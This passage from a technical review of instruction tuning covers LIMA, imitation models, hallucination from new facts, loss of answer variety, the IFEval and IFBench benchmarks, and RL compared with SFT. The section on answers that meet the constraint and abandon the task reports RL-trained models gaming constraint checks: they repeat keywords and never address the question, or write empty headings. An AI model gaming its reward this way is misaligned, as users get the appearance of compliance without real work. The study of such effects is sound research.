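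When told to choose a wrong option, the smallest model still chose the correct one in 71–96% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the largest did so in 0.5–4%. The other two tasks showed a similar decline, except on one arithmetic dataset, where the 27-billion-parameter model failed to follow the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter one. Models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters were the most sensitive to the wording of the request.

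Kung and Peng tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so their doubts may apply mainly to small models. However, Farajidizaji and Raina did not test the base Qwen models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement comes from instruction tuning.

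## LIMA and imitations of ChatGPT: what example answers teach

An instruction-tuned model may outperform its base model because the training added an ability or because it brought out one that the base model already had. FLAN's translation scores suggest the second, since a few solved examples helped the base model almost as much as tuning did. Most later work on this question concerns chatbots, whose users ask for advice, explanations and stories more often than answers to benchmark questions.

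### Demonstrations for real requests

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers or from the contractors themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these answers by SFT. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a separate model to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used RL to train the SFT model to produce outputs that the preference model scored higher.

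The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and on T0's, using about a million examples of each. Raters then compared each model's outputs with those of the SFT model. All the models had 175 billion parameters.

| Training of GPT-3 | Preferred to the SFT model |
|---|---|
| T0 data | 26.8% |
| FLAN data | 29.8% |
| InstructGPT (SFT, then RL) | 73.4% |

Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. RL accounts for only part of that lead, because the SFT model, trained on about one-seventieth as many examples, was already ahead of both.

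The 13,000 demonstrations probably did better than the million research examples mainly because they matched what customers wanted. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customer requests, while classification and question answering, which are prominent in research datasets, made up about 18%. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, though from different customers, so the comparison favours OpenAI's data and doesn't show that a small set of good demonstrations does better in general.

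InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its training data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompts. This suggests that training brought out abilities GPT-3 already had, though RL may have contributed as much as SFT.

### A thousand curated answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, without RL. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few consistent examples should be enough to teach that style and format.

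The LIMA researchers took 400 answers from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the remaining 200 examples themselves. They chose varied prompts but kept the style of the answers uniform. For instance, they left out Stack Exchange answers that were short, poorly rated or written in the first person. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model.

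Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots, in the versions available in April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, which makes it look stronger. Raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

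LIMA answered unfamiliar requests nearly as well as familiar ones. In a sample of 50 answers, Zhou and colleagues judged 50% excellent and 12% failures. In a sample of 20 answers to requests with no similar training example, they judged 45% excellent and 20% failures.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversations. The 1,000 examples contained no dialogue, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again, it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples are very few to teach a model to hold a conversation, so it probably already had the ability.

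Zhou and colleagues also varied the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade the model's answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers did not raise it. Varied Stack Exchange questions gave better results than wikiHow titles, which are all how-to questions, but the two sources also differ in other ways.

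A small dataset covers rare cases poorly. LIMA's dataset had 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, and the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious test prompts. It gave dosing advice to a user who wanted to secretly sedate a neighbour's dog.

The teacher-forcing loss on unseen answers is a poor guide to when to stop SFT. Both LIMA and InstructGPT improved while this loss got worse. InstructGPT's loss rose after one pass through the demonstrations, but raters preferred models trained for longer, so the researchers used 16 passes. Further training may concentrate probability on one good way of answering, which raises the loss on answers worded differently without making the model's own answers worse.

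### Style without knowledge

LIMA's results depend on raters, who can mistake good style for good content. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by training open models on ChatGPT's answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens from their broad dataset, which combined conversations that users had posted online with answers from an existing research collection.

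Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. But the imitations didn't improve on their base models in tests of factual knowledge, coding or general academic knowledge, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data helped little, but using a larger base model helped consistently.

The researchers also built a narrow dataset of 6,000 factual questions, similar to those in the Natural Questions benchmark, with ChatGPT's answers. The table gives the percentage of benchmark questions each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

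| Base model | No imitation | Broad conversations | Similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The broad data did teach the imitation model ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitation model's answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57% for the base model. When asked how one RL algorithm improves on another, the imitation model produced a neat introduction, list and summary, but the technical content was wrong.

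The drop on Natural Questions probably overstates the loss of knowledge, because the benchmark requires an exact match with a short answer. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between conversational training and this kind of test. The gain from the narrow dataset may likewise come largely from learning to answer briefly. Neither figure measures how many facts a model gained or lost.

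### Answers without instructions

If tuning mainly teaches a style of answering, the instructions in the training data may hardly matter. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this by training two 7-billion-parameter base models on LIMA's answers with the instructions left blank. In a second experiment, they kept the instructions but trained on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title.

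A language model then judged each model's answers against those of the same base model tuned normally on LIMA. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, where 50% means equal quality.

| Further training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA's answers without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
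| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on answers alone worked nearly as well as normal tuning. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to base models already being able to match answers to instructions. Given an instruction, the base Llama-2 model assigned a higher probability to that instruction's answer than to the answer for a different instruction in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% after normal tuning. However, the base model assigned any answer a lower probability than other continuations.

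Suppose a base model is given a request for a tiramisu recipe and assigns a probability of 0.009 to a tiramisu recipe, 0.001 to a cake recipe and 0.99 to a list of further requests. If training on answers makes both recipes 1,000 times as likely relative to the list, the probabilities become about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. The model then usually gives the right recipe, even though its training never paired a request with an answer.

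The results of training on narrow tasks are harder to explain, because a poem, for example, is a bad answer to most requests. The model trained on poems still wrote ordinary prose when asked how American states got their names. The model trained on maths problems used their format for similar problems and answered other requests normally, though it often ended with the four hash signs and a number that close each training solution. The model trained on chess, however, answered almost everything with a chess game, possibly because most games begin with one of a few moves.

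Hewitt and colleagues suspected that very simple changes to a base model's probabilities are enough. They wrote three rules by hand and combined them with Llama-2:

$$p(w\mid\text{prefix})\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(w\mid\text{prefix})\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid\text{prefix})$$

The rules make the end of the text more likely as the answer gets longer, make tokens less likely once they have been used, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With no training, this system won 24.4% of comparisons, about the same as training on the best narrow task. Removing any one rule lowered that to between 10% and 16%.

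These win rates measure basic instruction following, and the opponent was a small model tuned on about 1,000 examples. The pretraining data of some base models includes instructions and answers, which would make the results less surprising. OLMo's results were similar, even though its developers did not deliberately include any.

The FLAN experiments seem to contradict this, because training on inputs without instructions barely changed that model's performance. But many of FLAN's reference outputs were only a label or a short phrase, so they showed little of the style found in LIMA's long answers. The FLAN tests also measured whether the model did specific tasks correctly, while Hewitt and colleagues asked only which answer was better.

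### Where more examples add skill

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested models on questions that have correct answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P\propto D^{1/b}$, with no sign of levelling off after 1,000 examples.

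Their direct test of LIMA's data used the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3. They trained one copy on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o evidently favoured conversational answers even when they were wrong, which casts doubt on other comparisons that rely on general preference.

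The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell quickly, then changed little after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

This shows that 1,000 general examples don't bring out everything a model can do, but the additional skill isn't necessarily new to the model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports tests of the open model Olmo 3 on GSM8K problems. The base model solved 56% in one attempt, while a version trained to reason solved 93%. Given 16 attempts, both solved at least 94%. On these fairly easy problems, training mostly made the model more reliable at something it could already do.

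### Measuring how much tuning adds

Part of the disagreement comes from words like "knowledge" and "capability", which the original hypothesis left undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate, the length of the shortest program that performs a task well enough when it can use the model:

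$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\left\{\operatorname{len}(P):\ \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\right\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $P_\theta$ is a program with access to them. The program's length includes everything it contains, such as compressed training examples, a small set of added weights or a prompt. Adaptation is superficial if a hard task needs only a short program once the model is available.

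No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the measured lengths are upper limits. The researchers tested mathematics, translation and instruction following with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. By comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters occupies about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

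Getting the best available performance from a pretrained model could take much longer programs, from megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. These results reconcile much of the evidence from LIMA with that of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a little information achieves most of the change in behaviour and further improvement takes far more. They also make superficiality a matter of degree, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a cut-off.

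*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between SFT and RL does not settle the question either, because sufficiently good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while RL may only strengthen behaviour it already has.

### Selected examples against the full dataset

LIMA encouraged researchers to look for the most useful examples in large datasets. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) scores each example by how much it helps a model predict the answers to related instructions when it is included in the prompt as a solved case. It then selects high-scoring examples that are not too similar to one another.

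They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on a selected 10% of two instruction datasets and compared the results with training on all the data. The models trained on the selected data scored higher on most benchmarks. With Llama and the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, for example, using the selected 10% instead of all the data raised the GSM8K score from 47.5% to 55.2%. A language model acting as judge also preferred the answers from models trained on the selected data.

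IFEval, which tests explicit requirements such as length limits and required keywords, gave the opposite result. Training on the full data scored higher than this method and four others in all four combinations of model and dataset. With Llama and Alpaca-GPT4, the full data scored 48.8 and the best selected subset scored 42.4. Han and Huang conclude that following precise instructions depends more on broad coverage than on the quality of individual examples.

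The number of training updates could also explain this pattern. Every model was trained for three passes through its data, so those trained on the full dataset received ten times as many updates as those trained on the selected tenth. The extra updates might make a model better at following explicit constraints but also make it forget some of its earlier abilities. Training on the selected tenth for longer would help to separate the two explanations.

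Coverage also mattered in medicine. On the medical part of MMLU, Llama scored 71.3 after training on a full medical dataset, 65.3 with a selected 30% of it and 45.7 with a random 30%. Good selection therefore avoided most of the drop seen with the random sample. Developers have generally not kept their datasets as small as LIMA's. Olmo 3's reasoning line, for example, used about 2.3 million SFT examples.

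### Training on facts the model lacks

Teacher forcing raises the probability of the reference answer whether or not the model has any basis for it. If the answer contains a fact the model hasn't learned, training may teach it to make unsupported claims. The model in the prize-box example does this when it copies an expert's confidence.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first asked it each question with ten different prompts, taking one greedy answer and 16 random ones per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They divided the known facts by whether the greedy answer was always, sometimes or never correct. They then fine-tuned the model on one group at a time and asked it new questions. The table gives the percentage of correct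 answers.

| Facts used in training | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Always-known facts, best stopping point | Always-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random answers | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The damage is clearest in the last row, where, after 50 passes through unknown facts, the model got only 55.8% of the questions it had always answered correctly before tuning. Training on facts the model sometimes got right gave the best overall result, better than training on the facts it knew most securely.

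In mixtures of known and unknown facts, the model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. A simple equation fitted its accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of the examples are unknown, and the model has learned all the known ones but none of the unknown ones, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Accuracy falls to 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown half too. Stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the data avoids most of this drop.

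The experiment used one model and short answers, ran for 50 passes, which is far more than most developers use, and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from other work, in which learning a new fact makes its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. The paper also examines different types of knowledge separately, whereas earlier studies had mostly mixed them.

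New facts are not always harmful. Raghavendra and colleagues found that models already trained for multi-step reasoning learned and used recent news better than base models did. The order of training may therefore matter as well as the facts.

### Less varied answers

Tuned models often give similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. Earlier studies disagreed about which stage of training causes this. Peeperkorn and colleagues, who studied story writing, pointed to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Dang and colleagues, who studied reasoning, pointed to supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

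Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety after each training stage in Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
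| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both of the first two lines, but it restored some in the Instruct line. That line started from the Think model after SFT, when only 38% of the variety was left, and further SFT raised that to 62%. This may be because the Instruct answers came from a broader mix of sources than the Think answers, which came from two models. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the number of sources is the cause.

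Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. When the researchers compared only correct answers with one another, 38% of the loss remained on the programming benchmark MBPP and 83% remained on IFEval. Most of the narrowing on IFEval therefore affected correct answers.

In creative writing, judges preferred the fully trained Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, but the trained models' stories were more alike. A set of 16 contained the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. The tuned models' vocabulary became more varied, so counting different words would not have revealed that their stories had become more alike.

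The teacher-forcing loss is lowest when a model reproduces the full distribution of the reference answers, so the loss itself does not favour uniform answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this with experiments in which SFT brought the variety of a model's answers closer to that of the target data, whether the answers had been too similar or too scattered.

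## IFEval and IFBench: constraints not seen in training

Held-out tasks test whether instruction tuning carries over to new kinds of work. Researchers can also test a model on a familiar task with a new constraint on the answer, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They often choose constraints that a short program can check, because the check needs no human rater and always gives the same result.

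### What the two benchmarks ask

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of constraint. They attached one to three constraints to each request, used a language model to remove illogical prompts and vary the wording, and then edited the results by hand. One prompt contains the question "Who built the first artificial ice rink?" and requires the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The program that checks the answer only counts words, so the sample answer (John Gamgee, London, 1876) passes, and an equally short answer with the wrong name would too.

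The main score is the percentage of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. A second score counts each constraint separately, so an answer that meets two out of three gets credit for two. Zhou and colleagues also compute a looser version of both scores. The program repeats the check after deleting the first line, the last line, the bold and italic marks, or any combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. An opening like "Sure, here it is:" then doesn't make the answer fail, but an answer that is slightly too long may pass once a line is deleted.

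Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test whether models that score high on IFEval also follow other constraints. Its 300 prompts use 58 new types of constraint. Most prompts combine a real user's request to a chatbot with one or two constraints, such as never starting two neighbouring words with the same letter. In others, the task and constraint are written together. For example, the model must answer "What animal is the national symbol of the US?" in a sentence written backwards, letter by letter. A program can easily check for "elgae dlab", but this is hard for a model to produce because it writes tokens instead of letters.

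### The same models on both

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on both benchmarks in *Replay Failures as Successes*. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each model met every constraint.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.3 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 83.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 | 26.2 |
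| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.2 | 23.8 |

Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar gap and concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's small set of constraints. They point out that many developers create synthetic data to train models to follow constraints, and that Nemotron-4 340B's developers built theirs from IFEval's list.

Overfitting is therefore plausible, but we can't tell from the gap how much of it there is, because the IFBench constraints are also harder. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of IFEval prompts in November 2023, the month the benchmark came out. OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained GPT-4 on IFEval by then, so a model can evidently do well on the benchmark without training for it. Training experiments give better evidence, since the researchers control which constraints a model is trained on.

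### Training with automatic checks

The programs that score a benchmark can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from a public SFT dataset, attached constraints to them, and trained models with GRPO, drawing 16 answers per prompt. The reward for an answer $y$ is a weighted count of the constraints it meets:

$$R(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,v_i(y),\qquad v_i(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ meets constraint } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

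The training constraints were the 25 kinds from IFEval and 29 new ones, released as IFTrain. The model trained on them was Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT and DPO. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The largest gain on IFBench was on rules about word choice, where the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

The rise to 44.6 reflects both transfer to new constraints and practice on old ones, because some IFBench constraints closely resemble those in IFTrain. Both sets include, in almost identical wording, a constraint that a given keyword must appear at a specified position in a specified sentence. IFTrain also has a constraint that requires one palindrome, while the IFBench version requires ten.

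Several smaller experiments varied the training data:

- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **Kinds of constraint.** Adding more of IFEval's kinds to the 29 in IFTrain raised the IFEval score but had less effect on IFBench.
- **Range of values.** In one test, the limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in testing. Models trained on such separate ranges did worse on IFEval than models trained on the tested range. A wider range that included the tested one worked as well as the tested range or better.
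- **Missing categories.** Leaving out all constraints on length or keywords hurt the IFEval score most. Leaving out those on format or capital letters hardly mattered, but Tülu was already good at these, with 94.2 on format before RL.

The range experiment is the clearest sign of narrow learning, because the kind of constraint stayed the same and only the numbers changed.

The starting point also mattered. The table compares models after RL that started from a base model or from an instruction-tuned version.

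| Model family | Starting point | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Base | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Instruction-tuned (Tülu 3) | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Base | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | Instruction-tuned | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | Base | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 | Instruction-tuned | 74.5 | 44.6 |

In all three families, the model trained from base scored slightly lower on IFEval and higher on IFBench than the one trained from an instruction-tuned model. This doesn't show that instruction tuning hinders generalisation, because the models trained from base also used a prompt that made them reason before answering, with room for 10,240 tokens, while the others used their usual prompt format and had 2,048 tokens. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the higher IFBench scores. The Qwen model trained from base also did poorly at other work, solving only 15.3% of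 the GSM8K school mathematics problems.

They then compared RL with DPO, using the same prompts and checks. Starting from the same Tülu model, RL reached 89.7 on IFEval and DPO 79.7, but on IFBench they scored 30.6 and 29.3, so most of RL's advantage was on the familiar constraints. Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference on IFBench between RL and SFT when they trained models on data that included IFTrain. Across three small models, SFT on GPT-5's answers added 1.0 to 1.7 points, and RL with a reward for each constraint added 2.8 to 7.0.

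RL has trouble when a prompt has many constraints. A weak model almost never gets a reward if only perfect answers are rewarded. Rewarding each constraint separately can give the same reward to two answers that fail in different ways, so the reward doesn't identify which constraints the model missed. Zhang and colleagues therefore reuse failed answers with an easier instruction. Suppose a prompt asks for German, no commas and exactly 100 words, and the model writes 120 words of German without commas. Their method deletes the word count from the instruction and trains on the answer as a success, and also keeps the original failure. This raised the gains on IFBench to between 6.6 and 10.6 points.

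### Answers that meet the constraint and abandon the task

A reward that only checks constraints does not train the model to answer the question. One prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues is about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer must contain "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, six highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The trained model wrote the five keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned the shop.

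Other tests showed less extreme damage. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after RL. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points. When GPT-4.1 graded answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts without being shown the constraints, it rated the answers from before RL higher. That comparison exaggerates the harm, since a recipe that never repeats a word is bound to look worse to a judge that hasn't been shown the rule.

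As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scores general quality. With $V$ for the reward from the checks and $S$ for the quality score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

If meeting the constraint gives $V=1$, a good answer that meets it gets a reward of 2, and a list of keywords that meets it gets 0.5. A good answer that misses the constraint gets 0, which is still less than the list of keywords gets. With the remedy, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was 30, compared with 44.6 without it.

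Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, saw the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. After 180 steps the reward had reached its maximum, and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. After 390 steps the median was 18 words, and some answers consisted of empty section headings.

### Instructions that reverse a familiar task

Small models tend to make the opposite mistake of ignoring the instruction and doing the usual task. They did this when Farajidizaji and Raina asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the answer to a sum. Larger Qwen3.5 models failed less often, but the improvement was uneven, as four of the nine datasets show. The figures are the percentage of questions on which a model gave its usual correct answer despite the instruction, counting only questions it could answer correctly without the instruction.

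| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MultiArith (sums) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

On both sentiment datasets, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one. The wording of the instruction explains much of this. Each figure is an average over three versions of the instruction, and the 9-billion-parameter model's scores on financial news had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three. Its best and worst scores must therefore have differed by at least 80 points, so the model followed one version most of the time and ignored another. The smallest model could solve only about 16 of the 180 sums in MultiArith,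 so its figure on that dataset means little.

The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, they also read the answer from the first token's probabilities. A model had to find the right answer and reverse it without writing out any reasoning, so the test may understate what these models can do when they are allowed to reason first.

Wording also affects compliance with ordinary constraints. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 100 short requests with an exact word count, phrased in several ways. The models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Negative phrasing alone can't be the cause, because "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain version. Across nine models,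 putting the number at the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%.

The wording also changed which model came first. Claude Opus 4.8 led under the plain instruction but fell to fifth under "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 led. A benchmark that states each constraint in only one way, as IFBench does, therefore partly measures how well a model handles that phrasing.

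### IFBench scores in 2026

Ai2 (2026), the institute that released IFBench, published the following scores on 11 May. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured them.

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3–58.6 |

By autumn, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. Ai2's post described IFBench as not yet saturated, but five weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its overall index "due to saturation".

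These scores are about twice those of leading models in 2025, but they don't prove that models now generalise better. IFBench's 58 kinds of constraint have been public since its release, so developers can train on them, as they did on IFEval's 25. Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the overall index but scored about 20 points lower on IFBench. It did well on IFEval, where *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 89.1 under the looser scoring. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis thinks that most laboratories concentrate on coding and tool use, and that precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. If he is right, a high IFBench score may mostly show that a developer trained for this skill.

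The checks also leave out most of what a user wants. A program can count sentences but can't determine whether they are true, relevant or funny. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that many real constraints have no simple check and that some of their own constraints seem contrived.

### Constraints on part of an answer

LIFT-Bench, from Goldstein and colleagues, adds requirements on content and limits most constraints to one section of a document. In one of its 784 tasks, the model has to write about the Ice Hockey World Championships from a given outline. The history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and describe the first official tournament, while other sections have their own rules. Programs check the language and how often the word appears, and a language model judges the content. Its judgments match human ratings imperfectly, with an F1 score of 0.73.

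In some tasks, there is no outline and every constraint applies to the full answer, as in IFEval. Each score is the weighted share of requirements met, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The three stronger models did worse on constraints that apply to the full answer than on constraints for individual sections, even though the full-answer tasks have far fewer constraints. GPT-5 nano did better on the full answer, where it matched GPT-5.5. It was also worse than GPT-5.5 at keeping sections separate. When the researchers held one section's constraints fixed and added more elsewhere, GPT-5 nano's score on that section fell by 5.5% per step on average, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5.

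Goldstein and colleagues also released a training set, LIFT-Train, whose reward includes the content requirements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on LIFT-Train and IFTrain. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, in the last two rows, use instructions written by people and criteria that go beyond format.

| Benchmark | Before RL | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
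| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Unlike IFTrain, LIFT-Train didn't shorten the answers. But it added almost 40 points on LIFT-Bench, which comes from the same generator, and at most 1.1 points on any other benchmark.

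## A card game with changed rules: supervised and reinforcement learning compared

On IFBench, small models gained more on unfamiliar constraints from RL than from SFT. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) claimed that this kind of difference is general. They trained copies of one model with each method on tasks with a fixed rule, then changed the rule in the instruction. RL improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse. Later researchers closed most or all of the gap by changing how SFT was done, especially its data.

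### One hand under two rules

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. The instruction states what the jack, queen and king are worth. In training all three count as 10, and in the test they count as 11, 12 and 13. An ace is always 1. The hand ace, 3, king, 6 has a solution under both rules:

| Rule | King | A solution | The same formula under the other rule |
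|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 | 13 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 33 |
| Test | 13 | (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 | (10 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 18 |

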